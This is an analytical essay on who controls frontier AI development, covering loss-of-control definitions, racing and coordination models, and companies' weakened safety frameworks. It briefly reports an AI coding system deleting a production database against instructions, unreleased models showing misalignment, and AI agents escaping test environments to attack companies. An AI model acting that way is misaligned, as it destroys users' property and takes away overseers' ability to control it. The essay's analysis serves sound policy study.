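# Who controls advanced AI development, and who assesses its risks

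## What it means to lose control of AI development

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, from drafting a letter to writing software or operating a computer. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As their models have improved, legislators, researchers and the developers themselves have come to worry about "loss of control", which can mean two things. People lose control of an AI system when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop it. They lose control of AI development when no person or group can steer or halt the advance of AI as a whole, even if every system obeys its operator.

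Most published definitions of loss of control concern AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, limits the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models defines it more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, cite a real case that fits only the European definition, in which a coding system wiped an entire production database although its instructions forbade any change. The international report's definition excludes this case because people regained control easily.

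The database case also shows that people can lose control of a system without losing control of the development process. The operator could still revoke the system's permissions, the developer could retrain the model, and nothing in the episode stopped anyone from deciding how fast the next model should arrive. Conversely, people could lose control of the process even if every model obeyed them. Suppose four companies run models that always stop on command. Each board thinks the pace of development is unwise, but each company continues because it would fall behind the others if it stopped alone.

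In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that the industry is already in roughly this position, because each company can slow its own pace but none can slow the others. They distinguish technical control, which is whether people can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Institutional control depends on technical control, since an order to shut down a system is of little use if the system resists it. But being able to shut a system down does not settle who has the authority to order it. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some stake in the diagnosis.

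### Who takes part, and where someone could say no

Frontier developers depend on other people's money and hardware. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the main training run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Chip makers supply the chips, which some developers rent from computing providers. Investors provide the money, and the sums now exceed the cost of any single model. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Governments make the rules inside their borders, buy AI systems and sometimes invest in the companies they regulate. Their leverage is very uneven, as two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power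 behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026). External evaluators are people or bodies outside a developer who test its models or check its safety claims, and who can warn about what they find.

Developers build and deploy a model in several overlapping stages. They first collect and filter data, and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which produces a base model with broad but unrefined abilities. In post-training, they shape the base model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, then integrate it into a system with tools, filters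 and an interface. Deployment can then be internal, where the developer uses a model it has not released, or external, where customers or the public use the system and the developer monitors and updates it.

Someone could say no at several points along this path. An investor or a supplier of computing power could refuse before pre-training, which requires the largest commitment of chips. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving an outside supervisor the authority to halt training runs above a stated amount of computation, releases of models above a stated level of capability, and autonomous agents operating outside a sealed test environment. As far as they can see, no laboratory has yet named anyone outside the company who can halt any of its work.

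Formal procedures mostly govern release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment protocols that determine whether, how and under what conditions a system is released, and some rules now require companies to explain why they are going ahead. But by the time a developer makes this decision, hundreds of smaller choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, may have made the release hard to refuse.

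Internal deployment comes before public release and gets less attention. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that how a company uses its unreleased models affects which products exist later, and when. It also finds that regulations blur the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", so a working internal system can escape the rules altogether. A regulator that reviews models only at release may therefore first see a model after it has helped to build its successor.

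The stages of AI development are also becoming less distinct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the standard lifecycle for compatibility with existing standards, but concedes that AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions with little supervision, do not fit it. Tests before deployment poorly predict how these agents will behave later. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall them.

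### Control as a loop

Writers on loss of control seldom define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, people do not control the sunrise, which happens whatever they do, or the outcome of a lottery, which they cannot reliably win.

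Achieving a goal requires a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat set to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C measures the temperature, selects a response, switches the heating on or off, and measures again to check the effect. The heater must also be strong enough for a blizzard, and the thermostat must measure often enough to respond in time. Chin and colleagues call this capacity "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, and it includes both strength and speed of reaction. They also require that whoever is in control can reset goals when circumstances change and that, where several parties share the work, their separate goals are sufficiently aligned with the overall one.

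The paper also defines control formally. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" if the means *s* can reliably achieve the goal *g*, and "no" otherwise. Someone is in control of *g* if they have some *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". The same party can therefore be in control of one goal and not of another. Chin and colleagues treat Google DeepMind as in control of its long-term aim of building artificial general intelligence because it makes meaningful progress towards it. The same company may have no means of ensuring that the whole field moves no faster than safety research. So someone who sees control in a well-run laboratory and someone who sees a loss of control in a race between laboratories can both be right, because they have different goals in mind.

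Who is in control matters as much as what they control. An individual senses, decides and intervenes alone. A lorry driver who is dazzled by the sun fails at sensing, one who sees the ice but keeps up his speed fails at deciding, and one whose brakes give out fails at intervening. A coordinated group spreads these functions over many people, so they can become disconnected. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a promotion for a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. The company's investigation traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process. Approvers could have rejected the promotion, but some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

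Control is harder still to attribute to humanity, which has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Chin and colleagues nonetheless offer one case in which humanity behaved as if it had such a loop. Scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, states agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect, and the layer has gradually recovered. The case shows that control at this scale is possible without a world government. But AI differs from ozone depletion, which involved a measurable quantity and a known class of chemicals to ban, because AI capability has no equally clear measure or target for a ban.

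A more radical objection is that control of social processes was always a fantasy, so it cannot be lost. Chin and colleagues discuss a version by Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a society, never command it, and who recommend observing how it works and shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues reply that this already resembles control in their sense of the word. I put more weight on their other point, that without the concept of control we could not tell situations people can steer from those they cannot.

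### What a scale of harm leaves out

The best-developed way of grading loss of control comes from Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). For it, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. The authors placed these 12 on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They then distinguished three degrees:

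- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The scale is useful for distinguishing a deleted database from human extinction, but its measurements are rough. The paper uses the same dollar estimate for both axes, so a short disaster and a slow one of equal cost get the same position, and it acknowledges that economic impact may not be a perfect proxy.

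For the control of development, the scale's larger limit is that it grades harmful events. It would register nothing in a year without a serious incident, even if developers doubled their pace, outsiders knew nothing of it and no government could have intervened. A footnote also excludes the gradual disempowerment of humans because of its "uncertain nature". Apollo Research comes closer to addressing the development process with its "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could acquire, enough capability and access for a single malfunction to cause a bounded or strict event. Developers and their customers can deliberately bring this about by giving systems wide permissions under commercial pressure. Apollo Research advises society to avoid or delay that state, but leaves open who could impose the delay on all developers and customers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which adopts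 the three degrees, makes the link to the development process explicit by treating the weakening of developers' safety commitments as a structural consequence of competition.

### Four tests of control over development

Applied to AI development as a whole, the loop gives four tests. Can anyone see what is happening? Can the parties jointly decide what to do about it? Can someone enforce that decision? And can they do all this in time?

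Controlling AI development depends on seeing what developers do, just as a control loop depends on sensing. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, and least of all about models in internal use. Some of that secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but it still withholds information needed for control.

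Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026, leaders of the largest laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A shared opinion like this becomes a joint decision with a common goal only when the parties settle what each will do and when.

Intervening in AI development depends on enforcement, which is weaker across national borders. Regulation can sometimes restrain a race to the bottom within a state, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses that this is hard to do between states, where the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone.

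Time constrains the other three. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early risk useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. Delay is harmful even inside a single company with full access to its own records. In the events that led to the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic about two months before they understood its significance. Using AI to build AI could further shorten the time available.

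Failing any one of the four tests is enough to break the loop, although each can be a matter of degree. Passing all four would show that someone can steer AI development, but not that they steer it well, since a single government or a cartel of companies might pass them and serve only its own interests.

### Assessing, accepting and acting

A risk assessment is an organised judgement of what harm a model or activity could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the risk is acceptable. Evidence can narrow an estimate of likelihood, but deciding how much danger to tolerate, and for whose benefit, requires a judgement about values. Making these judgements is also separate from having the power to act on them.

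Different people may hold each of these. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the risk that its seals would fail in the cold. NASA's managers, under schedule pressure, accepted the risk and launched, and everyone aboard died. Better analysis would not have helped, because the analysts did not make the decision. In the collapse of the bank Credit Suisse in 2023, the failure was in the use of power. The Swiss financial regulator had voiced concerns for years and used many of its broad powers, but never the strongest.

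A frontier AI developer typically estimates the danger of its own models, decides that the danger is low enough, and proceeds. External evaluators contribute only to the estimate. Governments hold coercive power within their territory but often lack the information to know when to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that, for the pace of the field as a whole, different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and no structure connects them.

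## Why developers keep going when they see the danger

No structure connects the parties that could stop the field, so each frontier developer decides for itself whether to take the next step. An advance can go ahead if one developer chooses to make it, even if most think it unwise. This can happen when developers honestly disagree about the danger, because the one that sees the least danger moves first. It can also happen through rivalry, when developers agree about the danger but each expects somebody else to go ahead.

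### One favourable judgement is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everybody. All twenty mean well, and the one that acts has made the most favourable estimate. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning actors can take a step alone, somebody takes it more often than is good. One of the paper's real cases is Thomas Austin, who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, as many other landowners could have done before him.

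Their model has *N* actors and a step whose true value to everyone is *v*. Each actor sees *v* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the resulting estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. If the step is harmful, a single actor wrongly approves it with probability

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*v*)

and at least one of the *N* actors does so with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

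Suppose *v* = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor then goes ahead only if its error is larger than 1.

| Who has to approve the harmful step | Chance that it goes ahead |
|---|---|
| A single actor | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% |
| Any one of ten | 82% |
| A majority of five | 3% |

If five people with the same information each have a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, the group makes that mistake 58% of the time when any of them can act alone, and 3% of the time when they vote. But this assumes that their errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, five developers would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, the same as one developer, and a vote would not help.

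The curse also works in reverse. When a good step requires everyone to take part, any one actor can block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If a pause in AI development were worth +1 and needed all five developers, at least one would wrongly refuse 58% of the time. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause on similar terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a grading of companies by a nonprofit that campaigns against the AI race, the offers apply only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under identical and verifiable terms.

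As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity". People who could act alone for the common good should make themselves less likely to do so, by as much as it takes to cancel the curse. They describe three ways of complying:

- In collective deliberation, the actors share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. This takes time, may not end in agreement, and is no use when the information is itself the hazard.
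- In the meta-rationality model, each actor corrects its own estimate, as a careful bidder at an auction does, by supposing that everyone else's is lower. If the values of possible steps are themselves normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1, an actor should go ahead only when its estimate exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four.
- In moral deference, actors keep their opinions but let the group decide. They can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias towards action, though not the tallest person's mistakes.

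Deferring to the law leaves a gap when a technology crosses borders. If every developer obeys its own government, the unilateralist's curse applies to governments instead of developers, and the most optimistic government permits the step.

The historical record is awkward for the principle, as its proponents admit. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) conceded that under their principle Galileo arguably ought to have obeyed the Church, and called the implication embarrassing. The published version drops Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors who succeeded better than they remember those who failed. They also suggest that other forces, such as scholars' excessive deference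 to authority, may have made unilateral action too rare, so that the curse brought it closer to the right amount.

Removing the curse could make matters worse if those forces still operate. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that they do, and lists tribal loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. It recommends that advocates of caution argue from specific harms instead of a general rule of deference. One reader replied that earlier inventors mostly affected only when a technology arrived, whereas some future inventions could wipe out humanity.

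Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a better test of when the curse matters, which is whether later checks can catch an individual's mistake. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Society has built many such arrangements, which put individual overconfidence to good use. They are missing for rare but extreme disasters, under-regulated activities and new technologies, and Armstrong says future AI is all three. A frontier developer that trains a risky model cannot count on later checks like those in a drug trial.

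A vote among developers would still leave out most of the people who bear the risk. The 2013 draft raises a related worry, that a norm of deference helps groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, act together. The unilateralist's curse also can't explain why a developer would take a step it thinks is harmful on balance, since everyone in the model acts for the common good.

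### How a rival's position sets the level of safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled self-interested developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each team has a capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also its chance of avoiding a disaster that ruins everybody. Enmity *e* is how much a team minds losing. To each team, its own safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − *e*.

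Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. Accepting defeat is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the team behind. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which is worth no more, so it has no reason to. If the leader were any more careful, the team behind would do better by overtaking. The leader's best safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, that leaves a 50% chance of disaster. With full enmity (*e* = 1), the same lead would leave an 80% chance.

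Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows neither cannot tell whether cutting safety would change the result. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each ignorant team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages only a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that sees it has a large lead can be more careful, but close races become much more dangerous.

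This is a problem for anyone who wants outsiders to see more of what developers do. Anthropic faced a version of it in 2026, when it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its rate of progress. METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress during the study. Anthropic removed the details of what was driving the speed-up. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says they were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A supervisor bound by confidentiality could avoid part of this trade-off, because it could examine such details without revealing them to rivals.

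The model deliberately assumes harsh conditions. There is one race with one winner, and every gain in safety reduces speed. It leaves out customers who would pay more for a safer product. Some behavioural evidence still supports the link between falling behind and taking risks. In the game studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development while watching an opponent. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. However, players in a laboratory game risk far less than a company does.

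### Would a developer stop if the others did?

Suppose two developers agree that a race is dangerous. Whether they can stop depends on what each would do if it knew the other would stop. The tables below show two possibilities. In each cell, the first number is your outcome and the second is your rival's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
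| **You pause** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Stag hunt**

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **You race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, you do better by racing, whatever your rival does. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and get 2 each, when pausing together would have given you 3 each. The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each is tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. In this game you prefer a joint pause even to winning the race, so you want to pause if your rival pauses and race if your rival races. The tables differ only in whether racing alone is better or worse than pausing together.

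The remedies for the two games differ far more. Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is sure the other will pause still does better by racing. Penalties or rewards have to change the payoffs. Repeated play can also sustain cooperation, but Dasdan (2025) points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that this requires patient players, a game without a last round, and actions that everyone can observe. A race that might end in one side's permanent supremacy has a last round. In a stag hunt, trust may be enough. If the numbers above are treated as real quantities, a player does better by pausing as soon as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause.

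Advocates of racing to AGI usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out that view's payoffs in a table and reject it. They argue that racing raises the chance of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race too, and that the prize for winning may be smaller than advocates suppose.

Companies' public offers to pause if everyone else does cannot show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A developer in a stag hunt would make the offer sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma could also make it if it expected someone to refuse, since it would then not have to pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, repeats the blog's earlier description of Anthropic's conditional offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

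### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate when two states would move from one game to the other. Each state chooses whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields, or to pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. But a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, harming both states. The paper sets the value of a safe win at 1 and calls the damage from an uncontrolled system *C*. Unlike Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, it allows this damage to exceed the value of winning.

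Consider two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lowest level of technological uncertainty that the paper plots. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The paper's formulas then give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to do what the other does, as in a stag hunt.
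- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

If the loser still receives 30% of the prize, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When the gap in capability is wide, the leader can pause, but a state with a 5% chance of winning might raise that chance to 19% by racing. If the winner takes all, that state would race until *C* reached about 3.9.

A government that equates loss of control with human extinction would put *C* far above 8.9, so the argument for a moratorium looks strong. But it depends largely on the model's assumption that a racing state gains speed only in proportion to the safety it gives up. If the state could get the same boost in speed with a 1% risk of losing control, the thresholds would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 38 and 171. Two governments could therefore agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about whether to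 race, because one of them trusts its engineers to keep the risk low.

The paper establishes that racing is not always in a state's interest, but it has weaker support for its claim that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls of Americans and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. None of this measures what leaders in Washington or Beijing would give up to avoid a loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests the opposite. It notes that the Trump administration has used the danger of falling behind competitors as an argument against regulation, and warns that officials in a future race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. Two of the paper's seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition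 on superintelligence.

Dasdan is much more pessimistic, arguing that AI development meets five conditions that together make a coordination failure very hard to escape: there are many independent actors, their choices harm others, each does better by defecting whatever the others do, all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates, and cooperation is hard to enforce. He also judges AI a harder case than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in all eight respects he compares, including the difficulty of separating civilian from military uses, the difficulty of verification, the lack of substitutes and the overlap between economic and military motives.

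Parts of this comparison are doubtful. Dasdan counts low barriers to entry among the obstacles, which is hard to reconcile with the cost of a leading model and the concentration of computing power in two countries. His main empirical test is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. The behavior of states at war provides little evidence about whether states at peace could agree on restraint. The working paper also assumes that defecting is the better choice whatever the others do, but Roussel and colleagues show that this depends on how bad losing control would be.

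Dasdan has a stronger argument about verification, because it matters in both games. Roussel and colleagues concede that if states cannot check each other's compliance, they might be unable to sustain a moratorium even when it serves their interests. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single player, but in practice an American president has an election to win within four years, and the companies in each country are also racing one another.

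### What companies did with their own thresholds

Since 2023, frontier developers have published safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how to test for them, and what the company will do if a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examined twelve frameworks, eight of which set conditions for halting development. Meta, for instance, promised to stop developing a model that reached the "critical" threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

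The expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of them made their restraint depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the company must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. With version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

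Amodei gives a similar reason for building dangerous technology. He argues that many actors can build powerful AI, so what matters is how they do it. In his view, a leading company can show that responsible practices work and use competition to spread them, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take an interest in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also draws others into the race to superintelligence. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

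In *Silent Revision*, the most systematic record of the changes, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that was "substantially accelerating" research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version removed the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Companies' own accounts of the changes failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no human coded independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The companies also added 173 new commitments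 in the same revisions.

*If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, in The Business Times, makes the stronger claim that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them as competition grew. Two published counts contain the same numbers, but neither supports that claim. METR found that nine of twelve policies contained capability thresholds. Zhu found that changes mostly weakened commitments in nine of twelve pairs of successive versions, three of which belonged to xAI. Only seven developers had issued more than one labelled version. In Zhu's data, six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) made at least one revision that mostly weakened existing commitments. The data cover commitments of every kind, including thresholds.

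A weaker commitment also doesn't prove that competition weakened it. Well before most of these revisions, Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024) that the frameworks were first attempts, like the rough first version of a product, which companies should publish early and correct often. A company that had promised something useless or impossible would be right to withdraw it. Such corrections could explain much of the rewording, but not the clauses that make safeguards depend on rivals, because the companies themselves give competition as the reason for those. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also found that companies sometimes weakened commitments without a clear justification.

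Developers also face financial pressure. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays the argument that investors and computing providers will not accept safety promises that reduce returns, so even a company founded to prioritize safety must behave much like any other to stay at the frontier. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue.

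Companies do sometimes accept that disadvantage. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also cites the company's refusal to sell to firms based in China and its aggressive filtering of dangerous biological material. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. But as Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or will see when training begins. A rival willing to match the delay therefore cannot verify that it happened.

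## What insiders, other experts and the public know about the risk

Developers of advanced AI have private information about models they have not released. Outsiders often cannot check what developers say. Anthropic's rivals, for example, cannot check whether it really postponed its training run, and neither can voters, journalists or most scientists. But developers do not fully understand how their own models work, and experts who have seen the same evidence still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

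### What developers know and what they don't

Engineers do not write the rules that a large model follows, so researchers have to work out afterwards what its weights do. Frontier developers employ teams to do this, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a first in the history of industry. It also reports that the people building these systems admit they cannot fully control them because they do not fully understand them.

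The developers' advantage over outsiders therefore comes mostly from seeing what their own models do. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, work by AI agents and data generation. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release it. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers intended. Outsiders could not test these models to see how serious the problem was.

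Many researchers expect this gap to widen. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. By their count, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. A company that sells a model capable of AI research helps its rivals, and the chips that serve its customers cannot also run its experiments. But the paper also reports that only half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected companies to keep such models internal. Others thought the need to show investors growing revenue would force companies to release them.

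### Why surveys of experts seem to contradict one another

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2023 it polled 2,778 researchers who had published at major conferences and in journals. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

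Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics also declined, the results would overstate researchers' concern. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underrated her method because they misunderstand it.

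In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers who had published AI papers a more open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The survey ran in June and July 2024 and obtained 4,260 usable responses from 92 countries. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues see these results as a corrective to the attention AI safety research gives to speculative dangers.

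The two surveys' results are compatible because they measured different things. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about what criminals will do with it next year. Asking people to name one worry shows what is most on their minds, but not how likely they think any outcome is. The University College London survey has a self-selection problem too, since its final sample is only about 4% of the 99,516 people it invited. Its respondents also answered more than two years ago, before AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked real companies.

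The Forecasting Research Institute runs tournaments that compare the probability estimates of subject experts with those of "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting events. In its 2022 tournament, Hadshar reports, experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Participants had months to try to persuade one another. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Their record so far therefore doesn't show which group is right about extinction.

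Some of the disagreement about AI's danger comes from disagreement about how fast AI will advance. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panel how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

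*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the same panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who warned of imminent superintelligence. But the median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A year later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with an unreleased version of Claude. One early success cannot settle whether superintelligence is near, but it is a reason not to treat the panel's slower forecasts as the safe assumption.

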